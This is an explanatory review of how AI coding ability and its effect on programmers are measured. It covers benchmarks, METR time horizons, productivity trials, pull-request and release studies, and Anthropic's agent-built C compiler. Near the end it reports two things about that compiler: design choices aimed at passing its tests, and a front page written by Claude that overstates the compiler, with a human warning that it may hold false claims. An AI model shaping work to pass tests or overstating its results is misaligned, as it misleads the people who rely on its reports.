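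OpenAI traces these faults to how people write tests. A programmer who fixes a bug adds tests to check that particular fix, and writes them for colleagues who have followed the discussion. The tests were not meant to grade other solutions. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for evaluation, which would cost more but could keep the answers out of training data.

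### Whether a project would accept the change

A patch, or set of edits, can pass every test and still be unwelcome to an open-source project's maintainers, who also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's style and leaves unrelated parts alone.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

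Reviewers disagree about what good code is, so METR mixed the models' patches with 47 human ones that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR scored models relative to that rate, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. They rejected many for poor style, and others because they thought the patch broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The share of accepted patches hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many failures became less serious, with poor style replacing failed tests.

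METR does not conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and revises. Better instructions about the project's style might have fixed many of the rejected patches. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which real projects often require. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human fixes, which would raise the baseline. The human-written fixes changed only about 17 lines on average, so the study can't show how a large change would fare.

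Merging rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. That difference is only marginally significant, and it mostly disappears when METR includes only the models that led the field at their release.

### Extending one's own code

SWE-bench tasks start from code that experienced people have organised. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), Orlanski, Roy and colleagues had agents start from an empty folder and keep building on the code they wrote. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage the agent gets a new specification and its existing code, but not the tests or any record of why it wrote the code that way.

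One problem is to build, in five stages, a program that searches source code. The first specification covers only searching Python files for text and does not mention the later requirements. The later stages add, in order, support for JavaScript and C++, search by the structure of the code, automatic corrections, and support for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters rules for Python throughout the program, instead of keeping the rules for each language separate, will have to rewrite much of it at the second stage and again at the fifth.

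None of the 15 models got through all the stages of a single problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. This measure is strict because tests from earlier stages still count, so one early mistake can cause every later stage to fail. When Orlanski and colleagues left out the older tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the stages, and it passed the core feature tests at 66.8%. It usually built most of what the specification described but missed unusual cases, some of which it had to infer. But across the models, success on the core features fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last.

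Orlanski and colleagues also measured what happened to the code. They gave each function $f$ a weight:

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

$CC(f)$ counts the separate paths through the function, which increase with every condition or loop, and $SLOC(f)$ is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has ten small functions, each with 3 paths and 16 lines, and one large function with 20 paths and 100 lines. Each small function weighs $3 \times \sqrt{16} = 12$, for a total of 120, and the large one weighs $20 \times \sqrt{100} = 200$. Erosion is 200 out of 320, or 62.5%. In one solution to the search problem, a single function had grown to 117 lines, with branches for every type of rule.

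Erosion rose in about three quarters of the runs, and so did the share of redundant or duplicated lines. Compared with 473 open-source Python projects, the agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as wordy. Agents instructed to write clean code started with better code, but it then got worse at the same rate.

The human comparison is not quite fair, because those projects had years of review and nobody asked people to solve the same 36 problems. Orlanski and colleagues also excluded problems that leading agents could solve in one go. In the main test, the agents' instructions were only to solve the problem, and there was no later stage for tidying up the code. Working programmers are often in much the same position, though. Several newer generations of models have appeared since GPT-5.5, so its 14.8% is best read as a starting point.

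### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

Instead of only counting solved tasks, METR measures the difficulty of each one by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of its tasks, and uses the average time of those who succeed (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of very slow attempts). An agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success, $P$, for a task that takes people a time $t$. It can be written as

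$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $b$ determines how steeply success falls with length, and $h$ is the model's time horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is one half.

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can keep running. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people. The human times come from people new to the code, so a task that takes them two hours might take the project's own programmer much less. METR counts work as one long task only if its parts depend on each other, so a thousand separate one-hour problems would still count as one-hour tasks.

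When METR published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* in March 2025, the best horizon was about an hour, and horizons had been doubling every seven months. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of about twelve. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this had already made her January forecasts look much too conservative. But METR had few tasks that long, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

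METR then added harder tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months on average, so the pace has increased, although the tasks have changed.

The trend is much more certain than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons rose by 28 to 47% when the analysis included failed human attempts, and a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. In March, METR (2026) explained that a modelling mistake had inflated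 its results for recent models, whose horizons fell by up to 20% after the fix.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

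### Why a 50% horizon is not reliability

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate on tasks of around that length varied widely. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With an independent 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would have succeeded six times out of six on only about one task in 64.

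A user may therefore get very dependable results on one kind of two-hour task and none on another. Repeated attempts would help only with the third of tasks where results are mixed. A user can't tell from the horizon alone which kind of task they have.

Most employers would want a much higher success rate than 50%. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was only 25 minutes. The 2025 METR paper found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If that ratio still holds, a 27-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to roughly 5 to 7 hours at 80%. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

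### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple way to work out success rates at other lengths. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. A long task contains many steps, and any of them can end the attempt. Success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

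$$P(t) = 0.5^{\,t/h}$$

For GPT-5, with $h$ = 137 minutes, this predicts 25% success on tasks twice as long as the horizon and 12.5% on tasks three times as long. Setting $P$ to 0.8 gives $t = 0.32h$, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5 that is 44 minutes, well above the 25 minutes that METR's curve gives.

The error goes the other way for long tasks. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a more flexible formula:

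$$P(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

The number $s$ sets the time scale. If $\kappa$ is 1, this is Ord's model, and if $\kappa$ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. GPT-5's two horizons imply a $\kappa$ of about 0.67. These are the success rates each formula gives:

| Human time | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate | METR's curve |
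|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 20% | 26% |

The last two columns match at 25 minutes because both use GPT-5's 80% horizon. Assuming a constant failure rate overestimates GPT-5's reliability on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. Ord accepted this and withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

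The failure rate may fall because an agent that gets through the early part of a task has probably understood it, and can notice and repair later mistakes. Hamilton suggested that people's lower $\kappa$ means they correct their errors better. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that differences between tasks can produce the same pattern even if the failure rate is constant within each task.

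Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of its tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. It fails at 41% of all tasks in the first hour, but only 21% of the remaining attempts fail in the second. The failure rate drops because most of the difficult tasks have already failed, not because the agent has become more careful. GPT-5 always solves some tasks and never solves others, which makes this explanation quite plausible.

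A fairer test would vary the length of one kind of task and keep everything else the same. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did roughly this, with over 10,000 runs on generated tasks. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell by a constant factor with each added step, as Ord's model predicts. In the other eight, the success rate was nearly perfect up to some length and then collapsed. The study compared only three shapes of curve, none with a gradually falling failure rate, and most of its tasks weren't programming. Still, the results suggest that Ord's model may work within one kind of task and go wrong when many kinds are mixed, as in METR's set.

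### Early doubts about scaling up

The 27-hour horizon shows that small errors don't make long programs impossible. It was reasonable to think otherwise in 2021, when each added step in a docstring cut Codex's chance of success by more than half. If that had continued, tasks as long as a day's work would never have become feasible.

Agents now routinely find their way around large projects and break problems into parts without a person doing it first. It was also reasonable to doubt that a model could do either when Brockman, on stage, had broken the problem into parts himself. SWE-bench Verified alone would be weak evidence of this change because of contamination, but the rise on SWE-bench Pro and METR's longer tasks also support it.

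Doubts about code quality have held up better. METR's maintainers rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, and agents' own programs became harder to extend over repeated changes. Both results come from models that have since been replaced, and the maintainers' complaints about style look fixable. The decline over repeated changes may be harder to fix, since instructions to write better code didn't slow it.

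Unclear goals also remain a problem. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported. The research group Epoch AI tried six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on its own staff's work. None met the standard it sets for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

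The difference can be large even inside the companies that build the models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared figures from OpenAI's and Google's internal research work with horizons extrapolated from METR's results. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Those ratios are very uncertain because they depend on converting a general capability score into hours, and research is messier than most programming. Even if the true ratio were a tenth as large, anyone planning real projects from the benchmark figure would expect agents to handle tasks about three or four times too long.

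## Measuring the effect on programmers' work

A tool that writes correct code quickly may still save a programmer little time, because writing code is only part of the job. People began arguing about this within weeks of Copilot's release to its first testers.

### The 2021 dispute

Jeremy Howard, a researcher who teaches programmers to use machine learning, tried Copilot in July 2021 and was the early tester who got the superfluous `tar_dir` function. He was impressed but not convinced that Copilot was useful. He argued that most of a programmer's time goes into designing, debugging and maintaining code, so a tool that makes it easy to produce a lot of code speeds up the smaller part of the work and may add to the rest.

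Howard also compared Copilot with older code generators. A programmer using one of those makes a change by editing a short source file and running the generator again, whereas a Copilot user has to debug and edit the generated code. He also expected people to trust the suggestions too much, partly because they appear before the programmer has thought the problem through.

Michaël Trazzi took the other side later that year in *The Codex Skeptic FAQ*. Some programmers said their jobs didn't consist of writing functions from docstrings. He replied that they should be able to split their code into smaller functions and write the docstrings themselves. He wrote of errors, "If the mistake is silly, then fixing it is trivial." He thought code generation already sped up writing the routine code that connects libraries and services, which makes up much of any large project. He also expected it to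 raise programmers' output long before it replaced them. When a commenter brought up Howard's argument, Trazzi answered that people had always pasted code from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and that tidying it up was the engineer's responsibility.

Howard's view implies that gains from writing code faster will shrink or vanish by the time the software is finished, and that users will overestimate them. Suppose writing code takes a quarter of a 40-hour week and a tool makes it four times as fast. That saves seven and a half hours, or 19% of the week, which extra debugging and review could easily use up. Trazzi's view implies that programmers will finish noticeably more work even with an imperfect model, because its errors are quick to fix.

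Howard and Trazzi both qualified their views. Howard thought Copilot might suit repetitive code, or experienced programmers working in an unfamiliar language. Trazzi said in the comments that he wasn't claiming talented engineers were already coding much faster.

### Trials on short tasks

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), from Microsoft, GitHub and MIT, reports the early trial most favourable to Copilot. The researchers hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022 and randomly gave 45 of them Copilot. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that passed 12 visible tests. In each group 35 people finished, in an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

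The task, writing a web server, was similar to those used in demonstrations. The program was small, new and self-contained, and public code contains many like it. Peng and colleagues paid up to $160 for finishing within half an hour and as little as $20 for taking over two and a half hours, and they did not examine the quality of the code. The trial therefore provides good evidence of how fast people can get a short program to pass its tests, but none about maintaining it.

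Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022), in *Expectation vs. Experience*, got a much less impressive result. They had 24 people, nearly all students, do one short Python task with Copilot and another with an ordinary completion tool that suggests one word or symbol at a time. Participants failed to finish within the 20-minute limit five times with Copilot and twice without it. Finished tasks took an average of 9 minutes 18 seconds with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the average times are about the same if each unfinished task is counted as 20 minutes.

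In three of the five failures with Copilot, it generated incorrect code that participants spent too long debugging. One participant did not understand the function Copilot had written, could not work out how to fix it, and threw it away. Mistakes that may have looked silly to an expert were not trivial for participants to find. Even so, 19 of the 24 participants preferred Copilot, mostly because it gave them a starting point and saved them searching online.

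With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate gain in speed. Peng's freelancers could also check their code against 12 tests, whereas these students had to judge for themselves whether their code worked.

Some mistakes don't show up when the program runs. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) compared 33 people who had an assistant based on Codex with 14 who worked without one. On four of the five tasks analysed, the group with the assistant wrote secure code less often. For example, 36% of that group wrote database code open to SQL injection, against 7% of the others. In another task, a function had to refuse to open files outside a folder called `/safedir`. One participant added this condition to the prompt and accepted the answer, which only checked that the path began with `/safedir`. A path such as `/safedir/../secret`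 would pass that check but point to a file outside the folder.

On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it rated theirs. Those who trusted the assistant most tended to write the insecure answers. But the control group was very small, and after Perry and colleagues adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the overall difference in security fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The evidence that people were overconfident is therefore more consistent than the evidence that the assistant made their code less secure.

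### Experienced programmers on their own projects

Between February and June 2025, METR tested Howard's main subject, skilled people maintaining large programs, which none of these trials had covered. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 real bugs and features they wanted to work on and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each one.

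This order matters. If researchers count the changes people finish, a tool can raise the count just by encouraging people to split their work into smaller pieces. Here each task was fixed before anyone knew whether AI would be allowed. The measure was

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

with an adjustment for how hard the programmers had expected each task to be. The result was +19%, so tasks took longer with AI. The 95% interval ran from +2% to +39%.

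The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed the reduction had been 20%. On a task that takes an hour without AI, they expected to spend about 46 minutes, believed afterward that they had spent 48, and actually spent 71. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were further off, forecasting average reductions of 39% and 38%.

The programmers could estimate time fairly well in general, since their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But a programmer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never sees how long the other way would have taken. Screen recordings also showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and reading the output. Some said this took less effort, which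 may well have made the work feel faster. Programmers can also underestimate the benefit of AI. Peng's freelancers put Copilot's benefit at 35%, well below the measured 55.8%, and those who had only watched a one-minute video about it gave the same figure as those who had used it.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found some support for five. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They knew their projects very well, so AI had less to add, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. The models also lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, and splitting the work into small functions would not have supplied it. More than half of the programmers were new to Cursor, the AI code editor most of them used, but those who had used it before slowed down by a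 similar amount.

The result applies to 16 people, one unusually demanding kind of project, and the models of early 2025. Becker and colleagues thought AI might greatly speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

### When programmers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals are consistent with AI having no effect.

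METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it.

For example, suppose AI halves the time on five of a programmer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other five, saving 25% overall. If the programmer leaves three of the five tasks where AI helps out of the trial, the measured saving is only 14%.

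Some participants also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. METR concluded that AI was likely helping these programmers more than in early 2025, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much.

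The refusals suggest that these programmers valued the tool, since people don't usually turn down paid work to keep a tool they consider useless. But participants in the first trial also liked a tool that was slowing them down.

### Twice as many pull requests

If people won't work without AI, researchers can follow them as they start to use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this kind at a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study measured merged pull requests per engineer, using data on 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

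The average active programmer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues measured how each programmer's output changed after they started using it, and compared that change with the change among coworkers whose use had stayed the same. If one programmer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 while such coworkers go from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of AI is an increase of 18% (26/22), not 30%.

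On this basis, the gain was about 12% when a programmer first adopted AI and grew with use to about 46%. The rest of the doubling happened for everyone at about the same time in early 2026. It may have come from better models, automatic reviewers, or something unrelated to AI, so AI multiplied the company's output by between roughly 1.5 and 2.09.

There is little sign that programmers gamed the target, though public targets can encourage this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting the work into more pull requests would have made it smaller. Programmers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. They produced more new features as well as more routine changes.

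The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but programmers fix most bugs without reverting the change. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, describes less reassuring figures from Faros AI, which tracks 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams. Their individual gains had lasted, but review time, bugs per programmer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster. The rise in incidents per pull request is a more serious warning than the rise in bugs per programmer, which would happen anyway if each programmer produced more code.

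The company also offered close to ideal conditions for AI. It set no limit on spending on AI, and by April 2026 the average programmer was using $856 worth of one tool, Claude Code, each month. In code projects started since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older projects the increase was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. METR's first trial used only older projects, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

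### Why releases grew much less

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the stages of software development before and after a pull request for more than 100,000 GitHub users. They matched people who had just adopted an AI tool with people who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared the changes in their work about five to seven months after adoption. The tools were autocomplete (Copilot in its 2022 form), agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work on their own.

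| Measure | Autocomplete alone | All three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | about +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | about +290% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | about +30% |

The last column adds estimates from different groups of users, so no single group showed a 180% increase in commits. The release figure also leaves out autonomous agents, which cannot publish a release. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases did.

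People often adopt a new tool just as they start a burst of work, which would exaggerate the tool's measured effect. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a tool for packaging software that has nothing to do with AI. Its users' commits settled at 23% above their earlier level. Even if bursts of work caused all of that increase, most of the 180% rise in commits attributed to AI would remain, but the 30% rise in releases looks less certain.

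These results are compatible with the doubling that He and colleagues found, and the two studies' findings on pull requests are fairly similar. The increase shrinks at later stages, and both studies help explain why.

At He's company, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and human reviewers left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automatic reviewers made up the difference. The company kept its pull requests moving by having people look at less of the code, which a project that insists on human review could not have done. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the agents' patches that passed tests, which suggests that careful reviewers would also have sent many pull requests back.

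Then somebody has to combine the changes, test the whole program and decide that it is ready. Demirer and colleagues describe each stage with a formula that economists use for inputs that depend on each other. Suppose the amount of work arriving from the previous stage grows by a factor $x$ while the human effort at this stage stays the same. With the values they estimated, the output of the stage grows by

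$$y = \left(0.75\,x^{-3} + 0.25\right)^{-1/3}$$

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by about 3.3. For that increase, the formula gives 54% more files, close to the measured 51%. Applying it four more times gives 9% more releases, compared with a measured 10%. Demirer and colleagues chose the formula's two values to match these same numbers, so a close fit is to be expected. However large $x$ becomes, $y$ never exceeds 0.25 to the power −1/3, or 1.59, so even unlimited code would raise the output of the next stage by at most 59%. Agents raised output by more than this at the middle stages, presumably because they also open pull requests and do other work that people used to do there.

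The last limit is demand. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four app stores that Demirer and colleagues studied. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. App stores also exclude software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, as He's company does, so extra code could be useful there without appearing in these figures.

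In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises companies to make teams smaller and move people to the later stages. Doing so would raise the human effort that the formula holds fixed.

### What a share of code measures

Companies often describe AI's contribution as a share of their code. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). According to the filing, the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level. Anthropic had earlier that year given second-quarter figures of more than 80% and about eight times, according to SmarterX, a company that produces a podcast about AI.

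Such a share shows how much of its code-writing a company has handed over to a model. It is much stronger evidence of practical ability than a demonstration, because the code had to go, month after month, into software that the company depends on. Anthropic sells Claude and has reason to advertise it, but false statements in a securities filing can have legal consequences.

At He's company, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%. That share does not measure how much more the company gets done. If people had kept writing as many pull requests themselves as before, the total would have been ten times as high. It was only 3.1 times as high, so the number without the label must have fallen to about a third of its old level. AI was therefore replacing some of the work that people used to do themselves, as well as adding to it.

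The growth in code per engineer has a similar problem. In Demirer's data, lines of code rose far more than any other measure, and releases rose least. Even if Anthropic counted the same way both times, an increase from eight times to 45 times in one quarter surely doesn't mean that its engineers got more than five times as much done. Neither number shows who decided what to build, how much of the code was needed, or how long people spent checking it.

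Estimates of AI's share of code also depend on what researchers count. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions from programmers in the United States. Demirer and colleagues counted commits that carried Claude Code's signature and found that they made up just over 5% of commits to public GitHub projects in early 2026. Their count covers only one tool and misses any code that programmers commit under their own names. Neither figure is much evidence of the share at a company like Anthropic, whose staff build the tool and can use it as much as they like.

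### The predictions against the record

Trazzi was right that programmers would produce more long before AI replaced them. The autocomplete tools of 2022 raised commits by about a third, and the agents of 2025 and 2026 raised them much further. His remark about silly mistakes has held up less well. Students spent whole sessions stuck on them, people with an assistant submitted insecure code without noticing, and METR's experts spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output. Splitting work into small functions has mattered less than either side assumed because agents now do much of the splitting.

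Howard was right that writing code was not the main limit. The steep drop from lines of code to releases fits his argument, and METR's first trial found both the slowdown and the misplaced confidence he had feared. But he was describing a tool that never ran its own code, and he expected it to improve. A doubling of pull requests without more reverts is better than one would expect from his argument, at least for newer projects.

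His longest-range worry was that programmers who relied on Copilot might learn less and build up code that was hard to maintain, and that they might not find out for years. That question is still open. At He's company, AI began to write most pull requests only in the last few months of the study, so most of the work of maintaining that code was still to come when the data ended in April 2026.

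## Judging a large demonstration

By 2026 a demonstration could be a program of 100,000 lines instead of a palindrome checker. A program of that size is too large to judge by looking at it on a screen, but if the company publishes the code, people can run it, test it and read its history.

In February 2026, Anthropic published the code for a C compiler that a team of Claude agents had written. A compiler translates a program from a language people can read into instructions for a processor. Much of the world's basic software is written in C, including the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. A small mistake in a compiler can silently break any program it compiles.

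### How the agents built the compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project that Carlini ran as a researcher at Anthropic. He asked for a compiler written from scratch in Rust that could compile the Linux kernel. He specified a few features of the design but not how to build them.

Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked at the same time, each in an endless loop. When an agent finished a task, the loop started a new session, in which the agent looked for another task. Agents claimed tasks by writing a file to a shared folder, so that two agents wouldn't do the same work. No agent was in charge, and none had internet access.

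Carlini put most of his effort into the tests. He collected existing test suites for compilers and wrote scripts that tried to build well-known open-source programs. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added stricter automatic checks on each change.

The agents got stuck on the Linux kernel because all sixteen kept finding the same bug, fixing it and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini's solution used GCC, a free compiler that programmers have been developing since 1987. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in those files. If it failed, the agent could compile more of them with GCC until it found the one causing the failure. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

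The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. It cost just under $20,000, or about 20 cents per line of code, not counting Carlini's own time. The compiler built a working Linux kernel for three families of processor, along with the database programs SQLite and PostgreSQL and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most test suites.

Claude's compiler also relied on GCC for some steps. A compiler's output normally goes through an assembler, which turns it into machine code, and a linker, which joins the pieces into one program. The agents' assembler and linker were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's in his demonstration video. On ordinary PCs, Linux also starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this has to fit into 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that part. Carlini disclosed all of this and added that the programs it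 compiled were less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisation turned off.

The project's front page, Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, makes larger claims. It describes the agents' own assembler and linker as the default and reports that PostgreSQL passed all 237 of its regression tests. But Claude wrote all of the page except one paragraph, in which a human warns readers not to use the compiler, says of the code that "None of it has been validated for correctness", and warns that the documentation may contain false claims.

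### What outsiders found

The first bug report was about the example on the front page, a program that prints a greeting. The program did not compile on a fresh installation of two common versions of Linux because the compiler looked for two standard files in the wrong place. The fault is small, but it suggests that nobody had tried the compiler on a newly installed machine.

harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reports a more demanding test. Claude's compiler accepted all 2,844 C files in a standard build of the Linux kernel without an error. Linking them then failed with 40,784 errors, so there was no kernel to run. This doesn't necessarily contradict Carlini, whose video used GCC's assembler and linker. The blogger seems to have used the agents' own assembler, which may have caused the errors.

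SQLite did compile, and it gave correct results on 42 database operations, but it took more than two hours over work that GCC's version did in ten seconds:

| Operation | GCC, no optimisation | Claude's compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Insert 100,000 rows | 0.065 s | 0.113 s |
| Group and sort rows | 1.218 s | 8.39 s |
| Find values missing from a second table | 0.047 s | 7,432 s |
| Whole benchmark | 10.3 s | about 7,560 s |

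The blog's headline figure is a slowdown of 737 times, but nearly all of it comes from one query. Without that query, the benchmark would have run roughly ten times slower than with GCC. The blog attributes the slowdown to poor use of the processor's registers, its fastest storage, which made each step about four times slower, and to bulky code, which slowed it by a further two to three times. Together these could explain a factor of about twelve, but not the one query's factor of 158,000, because making every step twelve times slower makes the whole query only twelve times slower, however many steps it has. More likely, the slow version carried out far more steps than GCC's, perhaps because a compilation error changed how it searched without changing the answer, in which case "correct but slow" understates the problem.

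Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article with real measurements, gives a better idea of how fast the compiled programs ordinarily run. On eight standard C benchmarks, switching from GCC to Claude's compiler cut performance by more than 70% on average. One benchmark crashed every time on an Arm processor.

The most thorough test of correctness came from Regehr (2026), whose research group makes Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that generate random C programs to expose compiler bugs. An early report had found that Claude's compiler silently produced wrong code for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs, far more failures than its 99% on the test suites would suggest. The random programs are harder because they are full of odd arithmetic, but the agents had also worked for two weeks to pass the test suites and had never tried the random programs.

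Regehr reduced each failure to a few lines and gave it to the Codex agent to fix. One bug involved negating the unsigned number 8. In C, the answer is 4,294,967,288, because a 32-bit unsigned number can't be negative and wraps around to the top of its range. Claude's compiler could treat it as −8. After eleven fixes, the compiler produced no wrong code on about 200,000 new programs from each tool. With no failures in 200,000, the true failure rate on such programs is very likely below one in 65,000.

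This result bears on a disagreement about what the agents had built. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who built the widely used compiler Clang, read the source code and found design choices aimed at passing tests. He concluded that the compiler wouldn't work well on programs much different from those in its test suite. Regehr had thought this quite possible too, but eleven small repairs would not have been enough to fix a compiler that worked only on its own tests. Regehr's evidence is stronger on this point because he ran the compiler on hundreds of thousands of new programs. However, it covers only the part of C that the two tools generate, and someone had to find and repair the bugs first.

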